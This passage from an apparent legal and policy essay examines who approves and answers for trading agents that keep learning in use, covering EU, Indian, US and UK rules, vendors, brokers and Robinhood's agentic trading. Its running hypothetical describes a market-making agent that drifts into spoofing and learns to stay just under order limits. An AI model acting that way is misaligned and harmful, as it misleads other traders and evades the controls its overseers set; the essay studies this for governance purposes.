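The purpose of the guidance is a bigger obstacle. The 2011 text described model risk in terms of harm to the bank, such as financial losses, bad decisions and damage to its reputation. SR 26-2 is narrower and refers only to adverse financial consequences. The guidance on passwords was partly meant to protect customers, and the people suing in those two cases were customers. When the market maker spoofs, the bank profits and other traders lose. If those traders sued, they would be relying on a document designed to protect the bank from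 its models, and they would still have to show that the bank owed them a duty.

In its 2011 cover letter, the Federal Reserve addressed the guidance to the banking organizations it supervises, so many of the firms most likely to use learning agents are also outside the intended audience. A hedge fund or independent investment adviser could argue that it had no reason to follow guidance written for banks, and that different precautions suit a firm with no deposits to protect. A claimant would need an expert to testify that similar funds validate and monitor their models as the guidance recommends. Against a broker, FINRA's 2015 notice on trading algorithms would be better evidence, because FINRA wrote it for brokers and partly to protect markets.

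A firm can subject itself to the standard by adopting it as policy. Suppose an adviser copies SR 11-7 into its compliance manual, promises to validate every material change, and then ignores the policy. The SEC wouldn't need to prove that the guidance applied to advisers, since the compliance rule requires them to implement the policies they adopt. If the adviser also told clients that it followed banking standards for its models, that statement could be misleading. Firms sometimes respond to this risk by writing vaguer policies, but those are harder to defend as reasonably designed.

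Banks could also use the guidance in their own defence, by presenting independent validators, a complete inventory and working alerts as evidence of care. But under *The T.J. Hooper*, following industry practice may not be enough. If a system keeps learning while live, monitoring built for fixed models could fail to detect that it has started spoofing since its last validation, even if the bank's records are flawless.

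## When a changed model needs new approval

An approval covers the system that someone tested. On day 13, the twelve-day market maker has the same code, name and owner as on day 0, but it now spoofs instead of quoting. Regulators look for a material change, which is one large enough that a rule or policy requires the firm to retest the system or get new approval. They have mostly avoided deciding whether the changed system is still the same one. Rules set different thresholds, so the same agent could need new approval in one country but not in another.

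### European trading rules

The main EU rules are in the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6. Before a firm deploys a trading algorithm or makes a "substantial update" to one, it must have methods for testing the algorithm, and a person chosen by senior management must authorize the release. The methods must ensure that the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", and the firm must test for this outside the live trading environment. The UK has kept the Commission's wording. Other articles of RTS 6 refer to a "material update", a "material change" and "substantial changes", but the regulation defines none of these terms.

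Two of the requirements are hard to apply to online learning. A firm must record when each material change to its trading software happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. For the flip on day 12, the firm could record the date but not who made or approved the change, unless it named the people who built and approved the live learning. A designated person must also review any "proposed" material change to the live environment in advance, but the flip happened without anyone proposing it.

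Treating every update as substantial would make online learning practically unlawful, because each update takes effect in the live market before anyone can test it elsewhere. A firm could approve the agent once and then rely on monitoring and the yearly validation if no update counted as substantial.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) takes a position between these extremes. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, counts a change as material if it could affect how an algorithm or strategy behaves, how risky it is, or whether it complies with the rules. It suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component, replace a data feed, change an alert threshold, or use an algorithm in a new market. ESMA probably accepts that a firm can make small updates without treating each one as material, as long as it keeps track of their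 total effect. Read literally, the definition covers every update the market maker makes, because any of them may alter its behaviour, but ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. That warning would be pointless if each recalibration were already material. The briefing isn't binding, and a court could read RTS 6 differently.

Advisory systems are mostly outside these rules. RTS 6 requires sign-off and testing only for algorithms that lead to order execution, and ESMA doesn't count software as algorithmic trading if it only alerts a trader to an opportunity and the execution isn't algorithmic.

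### Fresh registration in India

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's markets regulator, has stricter rules for algorithms that retail investors use through brokers. Under SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a stock exchange must approve each algorithm, and the broker must seek approval for any change to it. SEBI treats an algorithm as a black box if the user doesn't know its logic and can't replicate it. When the logic of a black-box algorithm changes, the provider must register it as a new algorithm and write a new research report. The rules apply to all brokers from April 1, 2026, a date SEBI (2025) set after brokers asked for more time.

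Investors who write their own algorithms have to register them only if the algorithms send more than ten orders per second, according to the National Stock Exchange of India's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025). Finsec Law Advisors says that later changes to the logic of a client's algorithm also need re-approval.

SEBI does not define "logic". The market maker's logic could be its update formula and its rule of choosing the action with the highest estimate, neither of which changes. It could also be the way the agent turns market conditions into orders, which changed completely on day 12. The broader meaning fits the rule's purpose better. Investors who can't see inside an algorithm have to rely on descriptions of it, and a research report that describes ordinary quoting would be badly wrong after day 12.

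But the broader meaning would make live learning almost impossible. Angel One, an Indian broker, reports that registration takes ten working days, or seven for execution algorithms with disclosed logic. An agent that learned every day would receive approval for a version already ten updates old. A provider would have to freeze the model and release a new version no more than once every few weeks.

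SEBI left it to the exchanges to specify when re-approval is needed, so they could exempt minor updates. IANS's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets, focus on* (2026) reports that SEBI will soon issue detailed AI guidelines, including mandatory disclosures and human supervision of critical decisions.

### Planned changes under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with systems that keep learning, but the relevant rules cover only "high-risk" systems. ESMA states that AI-based algorithmic trading is currently outside that category, though the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review. Investment advice isn't on the list either. The financial uses listed are assessing people's creditworthiness and evaluating risk and setting prices for their life and health insurance. A broker's app would therefore probably be high-risk when it decides whether a customer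 may borrow money to trade, but not when it recommends what to buy. The Act does require an advisory chatbot to make clear to customers that they are dealing with AI.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as those for credit scoring, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products.

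Before releasing a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

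Suppose this rule applied to the market maker. If the provider had documented that the agent would adjust the gap between its buying and selling prices within stated limits, spoofing would be an unplanned change and could require a new assessment. If the provider had documented that the agent would adopt whatever behaviour earned most, the provider could argue that even spoofing was planned. A regulator would probably answer that nobody can determine a change in advance without being able to describe it. Providers assess their own systems for most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, so there may be no outsider to object to a vague plan before release.

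The Act also requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it uses later. For example, a lending model that rejects everyone from one district gets no data on whether they would have repaid. The market maker's large orders also create a loop, because they move prices in ways that reward it for placing more large orders. A trading firm has good reason to look for such loops even though this part of the Act doesn't apply to it.

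High-risk systems already in use when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider could argue that learning changes a system's parameters but not its design. On that view, a credit-scoring system released just before the duties begin could keep learning for years and stay exempt.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, has a more detailed method for approving changes in advance. Manufacturers of AI-based devices used to face the same problem as black-box providers under SEBI, because a significant software change could require a new application. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again.

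The FDA expects a plan to describe the specific changes the maker intends to make, explain how the maker will develop, test and release them, and give the maker's assessment of their benefits and risks. The plan should also state what data the maker will use for testing and what results a new version must achieve. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

In a 2019 discussion paper that led up to this system, the FDA gave the example of software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The maker could retrain it to produce fewer false alarms, as long as it still detected real emergencies as well as before. If the maker wanted to advertise that the software could also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, it would need a new review, because doctors would be using the software for a different purpose.

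A plan for the market maker might allow the agent to vary the gap between its buy and sell prices from 1 to 5 cents and its order size from 100 to 1,000 shares. Each weekend, the firm would run the retrained version in a simulated market where other traders react to its orders. The new version could go live only if it never spoofed in the simulation by placing a large order on one side and cancelling it after a fill on the other. A version that passed this test would need no new approval for narrowing its gap from 3 cents to 2.

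This works for weekly retraining. With live updating, the agent would already be trading differently by the time anyone tested it, so the plan would have to rely mainly on limits the agent cannot exceed.

The FDA reviews a device maker's plan, but US regulators don't normally approve a trading firm's models, so the firm would be approving its own plan. The closest US example in trading is the SEC's approval of Nasdaq's learning order type. The approval fixed the range of possible waiting times but let the model's weights change. Nasdaq needed it because exchanges have to file their rule changes with the SEC. Test results may also go out of date faster in finance than for heart-monitoring software, because other traders adapt to what a market maker does.

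### Code, behaviour or the calendar

A rule can require new approval when the code or parameters change, when measured behaviour changes, or after a set period. The table shows whether each trigger would require new approval in four situations.

| Situation | Code or parameters | Measured behaviour | Annual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live learning leads to spoofing on day 12 | Goes off at every update, including harmless ones | Goes off soon after the flip | May come almost a year late |
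| Vendor replaces a model without notice | Misses it if the firm can't see the version | Goes off if the new model acts differently | May come almost a year late |
| Market becomes turbulent around a frozen model | Never goes off | Goes off if the orders change | May come almost a year late |
| Programmer makes the code faster without affecting decisions | Goes off unnecessarily | Stays quiet | Takes place anyway |

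A change in code or parameters is easy to prove because a computer can compare two files in seconds, but the size of the change is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose the firm requires a review whenever an update moves one of the market maker's estimates by more than 5 percent. The estimate for large, quickly cancelled orders starts at 0 and rises to 0.14 on the first trial, an infinite percentage increase. The eleventh trial raises it from 0.912 to 0.961, or 5.4 percent, and the twelfth raises it from 0.961 to 1.005, or 4.6 percent. The rule would require eleven reviews while the market maker was still quoting normally, but none for the twelfth update, which made it spoof.

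Measured behaviour is closer to what the law regulates, and it can reveal drift from any cause. One problem is that small samples are noisy. Suppose a firm wants to know whether average order size has changed by 5 percent, and the standard deviation of order sizes equals their average. An average taken from 100 orders will typically be off by about 10 percent through chance alone, so a 5 percent trigger would go off more than half the time even if nothing had changed. With 10,000 orders, the typical error falls to 1 percent and false alarms almost disappear. An active trading agent might produce that many orders in a day, but an advisory tool with a few hundred clients could take years to make 10,000 recommendations.

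Live behaviour also can't be measured until the agent has acted, perhaps illegally. The nightly tests on fixed market situations described earlier can give a warning sooner, but only if someone included a situation that reveals the problem.

RTS 6 requires alerts within five seconds to help staff spot unanticipated trading. The firm must then take remedial action, which may include withdrawing from the market. But the article on alerts doesn't require a new approval before trading resumes, so a trader might be able to restart an algorithm that will do the same thing again.

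When reviews follow a fixed schedule, nobody needs to notice a change first. If a change is equally likely on any day, an annual review finds it six months late on average. A monthly review finds it about two weeks late but costs twelve times as much. India uses a cheap monthly check, the mock trading session, which NSE describes as mandatory for nearly everyone except individual investors who run their own algorithms. At present, all user accounts approved for algorithmic trading must take part. SEBI's *Consultation Paper on Draft Circular for Trading Software and Technology* proposes that the approved algorithms themselves take part, whether or not they have changed. A market-making algorithm that had learned to spoof would probably do so in a mock session too, though somebody would still need to look for it.

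None of the three triggers is enough alone. The least wasteful combination is probably to log every parameter change without reviewing it, require a review when behaviour passes a limit, and set a maximum time between reviews in case the firm is measuring the wrong behaviour.

### How small updates add up

A firm that lets small updates through needs to decide what it will compare them with. Suppose its policy requires re-approval whenever an update changes average order size by more than 5 percent. The system then makes twenty updates, each of which raises average order size by 2 percent. None of them triggers a review, but together they multiply the average by

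1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49

An average order of 1,000 shares has grown to 1,486 shares, an increase of 49 percent that nobody had to approve. Much smaller updates can have this effect over a longer period. An increase of 0.2 percent per trading day raises the average by about 65 percent in a year of 250 trading days.

The policy is also easy to abuse. An employee who wants larger orders but expects a reviewer to refuse can make the change in twenty small steps. Two Sigma had a separate approval route for small changes, and any firm with such a route needs to check whether several small changes add up to one large one. ESMA similarly says that when a firm slices a large order into smaller ones, it must check the total as well as checking each slice against a size limit.

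Comparing each version with the last approved one largely solves the problem. The increase is 4.04 percent after two updates and 6.12 percent after the third, which triggers a review. But as with the stability index, resetting the baseline after each approval lets the changes build up again. Twenty updates would lead to six reviews, each of an increase of about 6 percent, and a reviewer who accepted the first would have little reason to refuse the others. A 25 percent limit measured from the version the firm originally tested would force a full test at the twelfth update.

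The firm could instead add up the sizes of the changes and ignore their direction, but this would cause many unnecessary reviews. If each of twenty updates is equally likely to raise or lower order size by 2 percent, the changes add up to 40 percent, while order size typically ends up only about 9 percent from where it started.

### What the remedies cost

To compare the live system with the approved version, the firm needs a frozen copy of the approved version. It can feed both the same market data, block the copy from sending orders, and record where the two make different decisions. This roughly doubles the computing cost, which is trivial for the twelve-day agent but significant for one built on a large language model. If a vendor hosts the model and withdraws the old version, the firm can't make the comparison. The firm also can't tell from the frozen copy's decisions how much it would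 have earned, because its orders would have affected prices.

Storing the copies costs little unless the firm saves them very often. A network with 10 million parameters takes up about 40 megabytes, so a copy every night for a year needs about 15 gigabytes. Saving one after each of 100,000 daily updates would take 4 terabytes a day.

A firm can also limit what the system can do. RTS 6 requires limits on the price, value and number of orders before deployment, and automatic blocks afterwards. ESMA says that traders should not be able to override these "hard blocks" on their own or get around them by splitting orders. The same should apply to a learning agent, so the firm should keep the limits in separate software that the agent cannot alter.

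Limits cost the firm some legitimate profit, and an agent may learn to stay just inside them. If the firm blocked the market-making agent after 50 large cancelled orders a day, the agent would place all 50, because each still earned 1.4 instead of 1.0. A daily maximum makes sense for something harmless in moderation, such as trading volume. For spoofing, the firm needs to block the pattern of orders, which is harder because some legitimate orders look similar.

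RTS 6 also requires a trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions of a strategy and stay off until a designated employee re-enables it. A similar limit would suit learning systems. A firm could let the agent update any estimate only ten times before someone reviews it. The market maker's estimate for cancelled orders would then have stopped at 0.91, two trials before the flip. The agent would learn more slowly, however, and a reviewer who gets dozens of such requests a day may approve them without checking them.

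Rollback, which means restoring an earlier approved version, is quick, but it removes useful learning along with the harmful part. If the firm restored the market maker from day 0 and left live updating on, the agent would start spoofing again twelve trials later. Rollback can also cause harm if staff don't know what went wrong. At Knight Capital, staff removed the new code from seven working servers, which spread the fault to all of them.

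The simplest remedy is to stop live learning and release frozen versions at intervals. A frozen model may perform worse as the market changes, but the decline may be smaller than firms expect. In the crypto experiment described earlier, a gate that rejected most retrained models produced better forecasts than automatically deploying every one. Those models only made forecasts, though, so the result may not apply to an agent that places orders.

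### Answering for an approved process

No one can approve every update to a system that learns while in use, so someone has to approve the process that makes the updates. It is less clear whether that person, or the firm, is then responsible for everything the process produces.

The argument for holding approvers responsible is that they knew the system would change and chose to let it. An employer who gives a trader discretion is generally responsible for trades made within the job, even without having seen each one in advance. The approver is also best placed to demand limits and tests before the system starts learning. If approving the process carried no responsibility for the results, a firm could approve an agent once and benefit from never looking at it again. RTS 6 gives this view some support because it requires a firm's methods to "ensure" that an algorithm doesn't behave in an unintended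 manner, which is stronger than requiring reasonable efforts. The EU's new product liability rules take a related approach to makers of software that learns.

However, approval is normally a judgement about the evidence available at the time. Nobody expects an Indian exchange to answer for every trade by an algorithm it registered, or the FDA to pay for a device's later errors. The comparison with an employer is also imperfect, because employers usually answer for a wrong that an employee committed, and a software agent can't commit one in the same sense. If approvers were personally responsible for every result, sensible people might refuse to sign, or approve only frozen models, which can become dangerous in a changing market. For offences that require scienter, approving an update rule also falls well short of knowing about the orders it later leads to.

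The strongest position lies between these two and makes responsibility depend on what the person approved. An approver who allows orders of up to 1,000 shares has accepted orders of 900. If the agent finds a way past the limit, the approver's responsibility should depend on whether the limit and the checks on it were reasonable. If the approver set no limits, the approval covered any behaviour, and it is very hard to argue that the firm had only agreed to something safer.

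This gives firms a reason to write a plan that permits only a narrow range of changes, but the plan can also be used against them. Suppose the market maker's plan let the system place and cancel any number of large orders. The approver could still truthfully deny wanting it to mislead anyone, which matters under the spoofing ban. In a case about reasonable care, the plan would show that the approver had considered cancellations and decided not to limit them.

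## Dividing responsibility among developer, firm, broker and customer

An approver can set limits only on changes the firm controls. Many firms rent models that a vendor updates. Since May 2026, customers of the US broker Robinhood have also been able to trade through AI agents that Robinhood did not build or choose. The company that changes such a system may never see the orders it places, and the person whose account it trades in may not know about the change.

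### A firm that runs its own model

If a trading firm builds the twelve-day market maker itself, it controls every update and can keep every record, from the saved parameters to the order log. It owes its duties directly to clients, exchanges and regulators, and has no outside company to share the blame with.

Its contracts do little to change this. An adviser and a client can agree on a narrow job, such as managing one retirement account, but the Advisers Act voids any clause in which the client gives up the Act's protection. In 2022 the SEC fined Comprehensive Capital Management $50,000 over a clause that could have misled ordinary clients into thinking they had no right to sue. A similar provision in the Exchange Act protects brokers' customers. In general, a contract can settle who pays whom among its signers, but it can't bind a regulator or a stranger on the other side of a trade.

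The UK's Senior Managers regime identifies in advance which individuals can be held responsible alongside the firm, by requiring a written statement of responsibilities for each senior manager. To discipline a manager for a failure in that area, the regulator must prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity, and that the manager didn't take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. It doesn't have to prove that the manager knew about the strategy the system had learned. The British ban on manipulation doesn't require intent either, so a manager in London could probably be disciplined over orders that wouldn't support a spoofing charge against anyone in Chicago. UK rules also forbid firms to pay fines that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British markets regulator, imposes on their employees.

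It is less clear how much a manager must do about a system that changes by itself. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain, by the end of the year, what level of assurance it expects from senior managers over harm caused by AI. The government wants to make the regime cheaper to run and consulted on this in 2025. A manager who must show that they took reasonable steps has a stronger reason than most to insist on the limits, saved versions and behavioural tests that a learning agent needs.

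### A vendor that updates the model

When a firm licenses a model, the vendor decides what changes and when. Suppose a vendor replaces version 4 of an execution model with version 5, which places and cancels more large orders, but the release note mentions only better fills. The vendor's engineers know what they changed but don't see the resulting orders, and the firm sees the orders without knowing what changed. The surveillance analyst and the developer in the twelve-day example had the same problem inside one firm. Courts already hesitate to combine what different employees of one firm know, and they have even less reason to do so across two separate companies.

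A good contract covers information as well as money. The vendor can promise to give notice of each update, supply its test results, keep old versions, and let the firm stay on the previous one for, say, 60 days. These notices also weaken the firm's defence, because a firm that received one in June can't claim in July that it thought the model was unchanged. Refusing notices would be worse, since a regulator could call the refusal careless from the start.

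Contracts usually cap what a vendor owes. If the firm pays the vendor $200,000 a year, the cap is one year's fees, and an update costs clients $5 million, the firm can recover at most 4 percent of that from the vendor. The clients never agreed to the cap, so they can still pursue the firm for whatever it owes them.

US regulators mostly hold the firm responsible and leave it to deal with the vendor. FINRA told brokers in 2021 that outsourcing a task doesn't relieve them of the duty to supervise it. In 2022 the SEC proposed detailed rules on advisers' use of outside providers, but it withdrew them in 2025. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of US regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, held a roundtable in March 2026 at which some participants asked for updated expectations on third-party risk and for accountability along the supply chain (FSOC, 2026). Firms have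 an interest in these changes because they are responsible for models they often can't inspect.

The duty can reach individual managers, as it did at the British bank TSB. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform that a sister company, SABIS, had built and would run. The platform failed, and many customers lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined the bank's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to ensure that SABIS was ready. He had relied partly on assurances from SABIS that amounted to statements of good intention. A manager who accepts a vendor's release note as proof that a new trading model is safe would be in a similar position.

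Clients can also sue over what a firm promised about its model. *Tyndaris v. VWM*, a case in the English High Court, concerned an account that the investment manager Tyndaris ran for VWM, the company of the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li Kin-kan. Tyndaris used K1, a system developed by an Austrian company, to predict US stock futures from news and social media. K1 was supposed to adjust its strategy as it learned. Trading began in late 2017, and in February 2018 the account lost more than $20 million in one day. VWM then halted the trading. Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do.

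The parties settled before trial, so no court decided who is responsible when an AI-run fund loses money. VWM's argument concerned what a human salesman had told a client beforehand, so it wouldn't have required the court to examine K1's decisions closely. Such a claim is weak if the description was accurate when the client signed and the system drifted later. A continuing promise in the contract would protect the client better, for example that the manager will suspend trading whenever the model departs from its tested behaviour.

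### A customer whose own agent trades through a broker

On May 27, 2026, Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to a separate trading account. The agent can trade only with the money in that account, and the customer can disconnect it at any time. Compatible products include ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. The agent can also read the details of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including those it can't trade in, according to the same overview. The service began with shares and now also covers options and crypto, according to the consumer guide Finder.

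This arrangement divides control and knowledge among at least three parties.

| Party | Controls | Can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model and its updates | Requests, replies and the account data the agent uses |
| Customer | Instructions, money, approvals, disconnection | Trade notifications and an activity feed |
| Robinhood | The trading tools and the account's restrictions | Every order, from every customer's agent |

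Suppose a customer tells an agent to sell anything that looks too risky. For three months it sells one or two holdings a month. Then the developer releases a new version of the model that applies the same instruction more strictly, and the agent sells 20 of the customer's 30 holdings in one morning. Neither the customer's instruction nor Robinhood's software has changed. The developer knows about the update but may not know that it caused sales. Robinhood is the only party that could notice thousands of agents starting to sell on the same morning.

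Under Robinhood's terms, the customer bears the loss. Robinhood tells customers in its overview that "all investment decisions are yours", and says in the launch announcement that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. It also promises there that if a trade looks wrong, its support team can review exactly what the customer asked the agent to do and what the agent did. These statements are compatible, because Robinhood can review a record after a complaint without monitoring the agents beforehand. But its access to those records would make it harder for Robinhood to argue that supervising agents is impractical.

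The disclaimers probably protect Robinhood against a customer who simply dislikes a trade, but they protect it less where the law gives the broker its own duty. Robinhood must still apply its supervision and market access controls to orders from agents, and it can't contract out of FINRA's ban on facilitating frequent patterns of spoofing. Husch Blackwell lawyers, writing on LexBlog, read the disclosures as suggesting that the user is responsible for any civil, regulatory or criminal violation by the AI. Such a clause might affect whether Robinhood or the customer pays for a violation, but convicting the customer of spoofing would still require that the customer intended to cancel the orders.

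On September 29, Robinhood announced agents inside its own app. The company handles the set-up, offers a choice of models from outside labs, and has customers approve each trade unless they turn that setting off (Robinhood, 2026). It reported that customers had opened more than 150,000 agentic accounts since May and that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, calls these uses transactions, but the tools also look up prices and balances. That is about 200 uses per account per day, most of which are probably not trades.

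With the in-app agents, Robinhood controls much more of what can change. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a contract for employees who tested the product before release, describes an outside language model combined with Robinhood's tools, skills and memory. The memory draws on the user's account and past conversations and affects what the agent does later, so the agent's behaviour can change even if nobody updates the model. Robinhood logs the prompts, replies and actions. The agreement nevertheless makes the tester responsible for spoofing and other manipulation by the agent, "regardless of whether you intended it". The terms for the public may differ, and this contract limits Robinhood's liability only as far as the law permits.

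Roberts reports that Robinhood doesn't consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and sees a customer who follows an agent's suggestion as being in much the same position as one who asks the internet or a friend. That seems right for an instruction to buy $100 of a named share whenever it falls 2 percent. It is less convincing for another of the company's examples, asking an agent to read the news and build a portfolio of little-known AI companies. The agent then chooses the shares and, if the customer has turned approvals off, also buys them. The SEC has said since 2019 that a broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's account generally counts as an investment adviser. Robinhood would reply that the discretion belongs to the customer's agent. That argument works well for an agent the customer brought from elsewhere, but less well for one Robinhood supplies.

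The developer could be the adviser instead. The Advisers Act covers anyone in the business of giving securities advice for compensation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that genuine publications offering everyone the same impersonal advice are exempt. A chatbot that explains how bonds work is fairly close to such a publication, but an agent that reads one person's holdings and rebalances them isn't. Lawyers writing on LexBlog list the developer, the platform and the firm that licenses the tool as possible advisers, and think the SEC may settle the question case by case through enforcement.

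Lawmakers put these questions to the SEC on June 23, in a letter that the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026) published. Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026) names eight House Democrats as signers. They asked 13 questions, and four of them concern the division of responsibility:

- What obligations and liability do developers have when their agents trade for ordinary investors?
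- Does a customer's choice of an outside agent reduce any of the broker's duties?
- When must an agent or its developer register as a broker, dealer or adviser?
- Must agents, or the people who provide or control them, act in the user's best interest, disclose conflicts and keep records?

The lawmakers also asked whether the SEC had given any platform or developer formal approval or guidance before agentic trading began, and whether it needs new powers from Congress. They requested answers by July 31. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a post on a personal blog, found no public response as of August 13, and none appears to have come out since. The post also notes that the signers belonged to the minority party and that their letter was a request, not a subpoena.

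The closest thing to an answer came before the letter, when Atkins (2026), speaking as SEC chairman but only for himself, said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". That covers a broker's own tools, but as elmerdata.ai observes, it is unclear who has deployed an agent when one company supplies the account, another supplies the model, and the customer connects them. Hall expects the key question of the next decade to be who is responsible for putting a system into the market, and in this case all three parties have done part of that.

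A customer who loses money may have to bring two cases, and in each one the defendant can blame the other company. Disputes with a US broker normally go to FINRA arbitration, where the arbitrators rarely give reasons. A claim against the developer goes elsewhere, under terms that may limit damages to what the customer paid for the service. Under such a limit, a customer who lost $18,000 in 20 forced sales after paying $240 for a year's subscription could recover at most $240 from the developer. Almazora quotes FINRA's warning that "limited auditability" may compound the risks of agents that act with little human checking. Poor records would hurt the customer most, since the customer has to prove what happened.

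### Liability for another party's violation

A party that placed no orders can still be liable for helping the one that did. The SEC can sue anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial assistance to a securities violation. Private investors can't sue helpers under section 10(b), because the Supreme Court ruled in *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank* (1994) that the section doesn't cover aiding and abetting. In futures cases, both the CFTC and private claimants can sue for aiding and abetting, but must prove the helper acted willfully.

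A broker is most likely to incur such liability by ignoring warnings about a customer. The SEC sued Lek Securities and its chief executive alongside the Ukrainian traders, and the company and the executive settled in 2019. A broker that kept serving a customer after repeated alerts about the customer's AI agent would risk a similar case, whatever its terms of service said about monitoring.

A developer can defend itself more easily. Prosecutors couldn't convict Thakkar even though he had built a function that one trader specifically wanted. A company that sells the same general-purpose model to millions of people would also cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which families of people killed by terrorists sued social media companies whose services the terrorist group used. The Supreme Court decided that offering a service to the general public, with algorithms that treated the group's posts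 like any others, did not amount to aiding the attack. The case concerned an anti-terrorism statute, but the Court drew on general principles of aiding and abetting. The defence weakens once the developer learns what a particular customer's agent is doing.

A person can aid and abet a violation only if someone else commits one. Suppose a vendor's engineer knows that version 5 spoofs, but nobody at the licensing firm suspects it. If the statute requires intent, the firm has committed no offence for the engineer to have aided. Federal criminal law fills this gap by treating anyone who willfully causes another to do a criminal act as if they had done it themselves, and the Commodity Exchange Act has a similar provision. Prosecutors could therefore charge the engineer as the spoofer and treat the firm as an innocent instrument. These provisions wouldn't help prosecutors if nobody at either company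 knew about the spoofing.

The law on controlling persons has the same gap as the duty to supervise. Under the Exchange Act, someone who controls a violator is liable along with it, unless the controller acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. An owner who dominates a trading firm could be liable for the firm's fraud. But the violator has to be a person, so a manager who controls a trading agent isn't liable under this provision for what the agent does.

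When several defendants lose a private case under the Exchange Act, what each one owes depends on what it knew. Suppose investors lost $10 million, and the jury assigns 50 percent of the responsibility to the firm, 30 percent to the vendor and 20 percent to the broker. If the firm knew about the fraud, the investors can collect the whole $10 million from it. A vendor that was only reckless normally owes its own $3 million, plus in some cases part of what the others can't pay. A warning about drift can therefore more than double what a defendant owes, even if its part in the events stays the same.

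### Rules that assign responsibility outright

Under a February 2025 regulation from SEBI, India's securities regulator, a regulated firm that uses AI is solely responsible for the output it relies on, the security of investors' data, and compliance with the law. This holds whether the firm built or bought the tool, and whatever the scale of its use. If a vendor's update makes an adviser's model recommend unsuitable shares, SEBI can hold the adviser responsible without first deciding who caused the change. The adviser can presumably still claim money from the vendor under their contract.

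SEBI's rules on retail algorithms treat the broker as the principal and the outside algorithm provider as its agent when the provider's software reaches the market through the broker. They also make the broker responsible for handling investors' complaints about algorithmic trading. Robinhood's disclaimers take nearly the opposite position. The Indian rules are easier for investors to use, but a broker that is responsible for every provider will probably admit fewer of them, and small developers may struggle to find a broker.

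California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, instead removes a defence. In civil cases, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A Canadian tribunal had rejected a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), where the airline suggested that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about fares.

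The California law doesn't create a new claim or make anyone strictly liable. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. A developer, a broker and a customer could all be barred from blaming the agent but still blame each other. Suppose an investor loses $100,000, and a jury finds the vendor 60 percent at fault, the advisory firm 30 percent and the investor 10 percent. For financial losses, California lets the investor collect the remaining $90,000 from either company, so the firm may have to pay the vendor's share if the vendor is insolvent. The investor would first need a valid claim, and negligence claims are difficult when the loss is purely financial. A state law of this kind also can't supply the scienter that a federal fraud claim requires.

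The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is the only one of these laws written with continued learning in mind. It applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, and counts software as a product. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable without proof of fault, and a contract can't exclude this liability towards the injured person. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after release. The directive's preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

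The directive also normally lets manufacturers argue that a product was sound when it was sold, but not if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within their control. Anyone else who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, takes on the manufacturer's liability. Under the preamble, continuous learning can count as a substantial modification, in which case the law treats the product as newly released on the date of the change. On those principles, the developer of the twelve-day market maker couldn't escape liability by proving that the agent did nothing but quote prices on day 0.

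But the directive would not help the traders whom the market maker misled. It entitles individuals to compensation for death, personal injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use professionally, but not for pure financial loss. A customer might have a claim if an investment app corrupted the file that held their only key to a crypto wallet, but not if the app sold the same coins at a terrible price. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove fault in claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025. For a trading loss, an investor therefore has to rely on financial regulation, a contract or national negligence law, which differs between member states.

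## Proposals to replace or supplement intent

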